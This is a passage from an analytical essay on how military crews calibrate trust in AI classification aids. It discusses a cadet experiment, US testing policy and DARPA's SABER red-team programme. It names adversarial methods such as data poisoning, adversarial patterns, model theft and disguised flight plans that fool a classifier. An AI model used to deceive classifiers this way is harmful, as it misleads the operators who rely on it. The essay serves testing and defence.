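The invented crew show how much this could help. On the first night of the war, the aid labelled 88 tracks harmless, and 11 of them were hostile. Suppose that 70 of the 77 truly harmless tracks matched a filed flight plan and none of the hostile ones did.

| Tracks labelled "harmless" | Number | Labels that were right |
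|---|---|---|
| With a matching flight plan | 70 | 100% |
| Without one | 18 | 39% |

If the crew accept the labels in the first group and sort the other 18 tracks by hand, they miss about three hostile aircraft and raise about five false alarms. Sorting all 88 by hand would catch no more hostile aircraft but would raise about four times as many false alarms.

All of this depends on the flight plans. If five of the ten disguised aircraft take the place of airliners on filed routes, they join the group that the crew no longer check. The crew then miss about seven hostile aircraft, which is still better than the 11 they would miss by accepting every label, but they have no doubts about five of the seven.

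To know when to distrust the classifier, the crew need a sign of attack that they can observe and that the enemy cannot easily hide or fake. Heavy jamming usually provides one, but a well-made false identity may not. The crew also have to know what the sign means, either from seeing the attack in an exercise or from knowing how the classifier works.

Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that people can trust some parts of an aid more than others, since their students learned to distrust the aid when it was silent but not when it gave a diagnosis. That is useful if the enemy attacks the part they distrust. It is less clear that people can vary their trust in a single function across many different conditions.

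The aid itself could signal when its accuracy may have dropped. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that showing people an aid's confidence from moment to moment calibrated their trust better than telling them only its overall reliability. Researchers working on automated dogfighting have proposed comparing the pilot's trust, measured partly by heart rate and eye movements, with how the automation has performed in similar situations. Both ideas may fail against a new kind of attack, because a deceived classifier can be very confident in a wrong answer and there would be no similar situations on record.

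### Cadets and mistaken advice

In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues compared people with and without military training, but did not assign who received it. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden.

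In most rounds, people could change their answer after hearing from the algorithm or the human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested, and the advice was randomly right or wrong.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors in the easier rounds, where people could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. The denominators include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

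The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. By Kahn and colleagues' count, they rejected it in 44.4 per cent of rounds, against 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures probably overstate aversion to the algorithm, because they seem to count a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer as having rejected correct advice. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with advice from the algorithm. Leaving out the rounds in which the advice matched the first answer would have removed about half.

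The two groups also responded differently to claims about testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The public's rates were nearly the same in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). A well-trained officer should pay attention to test results, but trust based on them is only as good as the tests, and an algorithm can be "extensively tested" without anyone having tried to fool it.

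The cadets' lower error rate may not be due entirely to West Point. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft from its wings and tail does not depend on knowing about technology.

A larger limitation is that the advice was as likely to be wrong in the first round as in the last, so nobody had a chance to get used to a good aid before it failed. The experiment also could not measure missed events, because people always classified the aircraft before they heard the advice. The results suggest that officers can learn to resist bad advice in general, but they do not show that the same cadets would resist it after five years with an aid that had hardly ever been wrong.

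### What the rules require of tests

If officers trust an aid because it has passed its tests, the tests need to include an enemy. US policy already requires this for weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Kahn and colleagues still cited it in May 2026 as the US policy on human oversight of the use of force.

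The directive also tells the armed services to review their training so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. On paper, this requires the services to give crews the experience that an ordinary exercise leaves out.

Testers can include only countermeasures that their own side has thought of and can reproduce. The directive does not set a minimum accuracy under attack or say how many attacked cases a test should contain. It covers weapon systems, including those that pick out possible targets for a person to approve, but it does not clearly cover separate software that gives a headquarters a list of targets. Some of the newest aids may therefore fall outside the rule that most directly addresses the problem.

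A committee of the US National Academies found in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing such systems. It also recognised that tests before a system enters service cannot cover everything it will meet, and that its performance can fall when conditions differ from its training data or an enemy manipulates its inputs. The committee wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life.

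Exercises cannot cover every combination of conditions, as a rough calculation shows. If a radar aid might face ten kinds of jamming, ten kinds of decoy, ten flight profiles and five kinds of weather, there are 5,000 combinations. Testing each one on 20 tracks would take 100,000 tracks, or 1,000 exercises the size of the invented crew's.

Testers can still learn a lot by trying the combinations that an intelligent opponent would choose. This is the idea behind SABER, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack the AI in military systems such as drones and ground vehicles under realistic conditions. Its methods include corrupting training data, putting patterns on objects to mislead a camera, and stealing a copy of a model to study its weaknesses. Researchers had shown many such attacks in laboratories, but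 it was unclear how much they would matter on a battlefield.

SABER's main purpose is to find out how the machine fails. If real crews took part without knowing when the attack would begin, a red team could also measure how long they take to notice the failure. Such a test would resemble a crew's situation on the first night of a war more closely than any experiment described so far, although the crew would still know they were being tested.

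Other recent testing has involved users but not a battlefield enemy. In January 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office reported on an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts found over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases in chatbots for military medicine. This shows that a large group of ordinary users can find many problems, but chatbots that summarise medical notes fail very differently from a classifier facing decoys.

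The capacity to do more of this work has also shrunk. The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. Five months later, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46.

### The costs of realistic attacks in exercises

Crews can practise against a real jammer only when it is transmitting, and other countries listen to military exercises. They may learn which jamming methods the force knows about and how its crews respond. If the force copies a method that the enemy is keeping in reserve, it reveals that it has discovered the method, and the enemy may replace it with one that nobody has seen. Jamming satellite navigation can also disrupt civil aircraft, which limits where and when a force can practise.

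Simulators avoid most of these risks. An instructor can make a simulated aid label a bomber harmless without transmitting anything or telling the crew how an enemy would cause the error. Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that even one such error could make people check the aid more carefully for some time. But the crew would not learn what a real attack looks like, so they would have little basis for deciding when to trust the aid. The force could show them the real signs in a closed briefing, but someone might leak them.

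Attacks also take time away from other training, and hours with live aircraft are scarce. While the aid is failing, crews are not learning to use it well. A deception that works too well on the first morning can spoil the exercise for every other unit. These are good reasons to keep the attack short, and twenty attacked tracks would be enough to show the crew that a method is dangerous. If the aid gets only four right, its true reliability against that method is very likely below 45 per cent, far worse than the 75 per cent the crew manage by hand.

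A short attack could also let the force measure how well its crews do without the aid, if it has not already done so. To do this, the instructors would have to record how the crew classified each track by hand, including the tracks that were not attacked.

The remaining drawback is needless distrust. If harsh drills led the hypothetical crew to accept the aid's label on half of their tracks instead of nine in ten, then by the earlier calculations their errors would roughly double while the aid was working well. The change would reduce their total errors only if more than about 36 per cent of their decisions came under heavy attack. Making crews suspicious of everything is therefore a poor choice unless errors under attack are much more harmful than other errors.

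The frequency of attacks in drills also matters. A crew whose aid fails in every second exercise may come to expect the same failure rate in war, which could be as wrong as expecting the aid never to fail. The experiment with 40 people is somewhat reassuring because those who had trained with a system that was right only half the time did not behave very differently afterwards. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study also regained most of their trust after a run of correct diagnoses. Both groups kept using the system, so they could see that it was working.

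Instructors can reduce the risk further in the debriefing by showing the crew which tracks were attacked, how the aid handled the others, and what the crew could have noticed at the time. The crew then have a reason to distrust particular labels and keep using the rest. This works only if the attack left signs the crew could have noticed. If it didn't, the instructors may have to tell the crew that nothing on their screen would have warned them, and that they would have needed another radar or a radio call to detect the attack.
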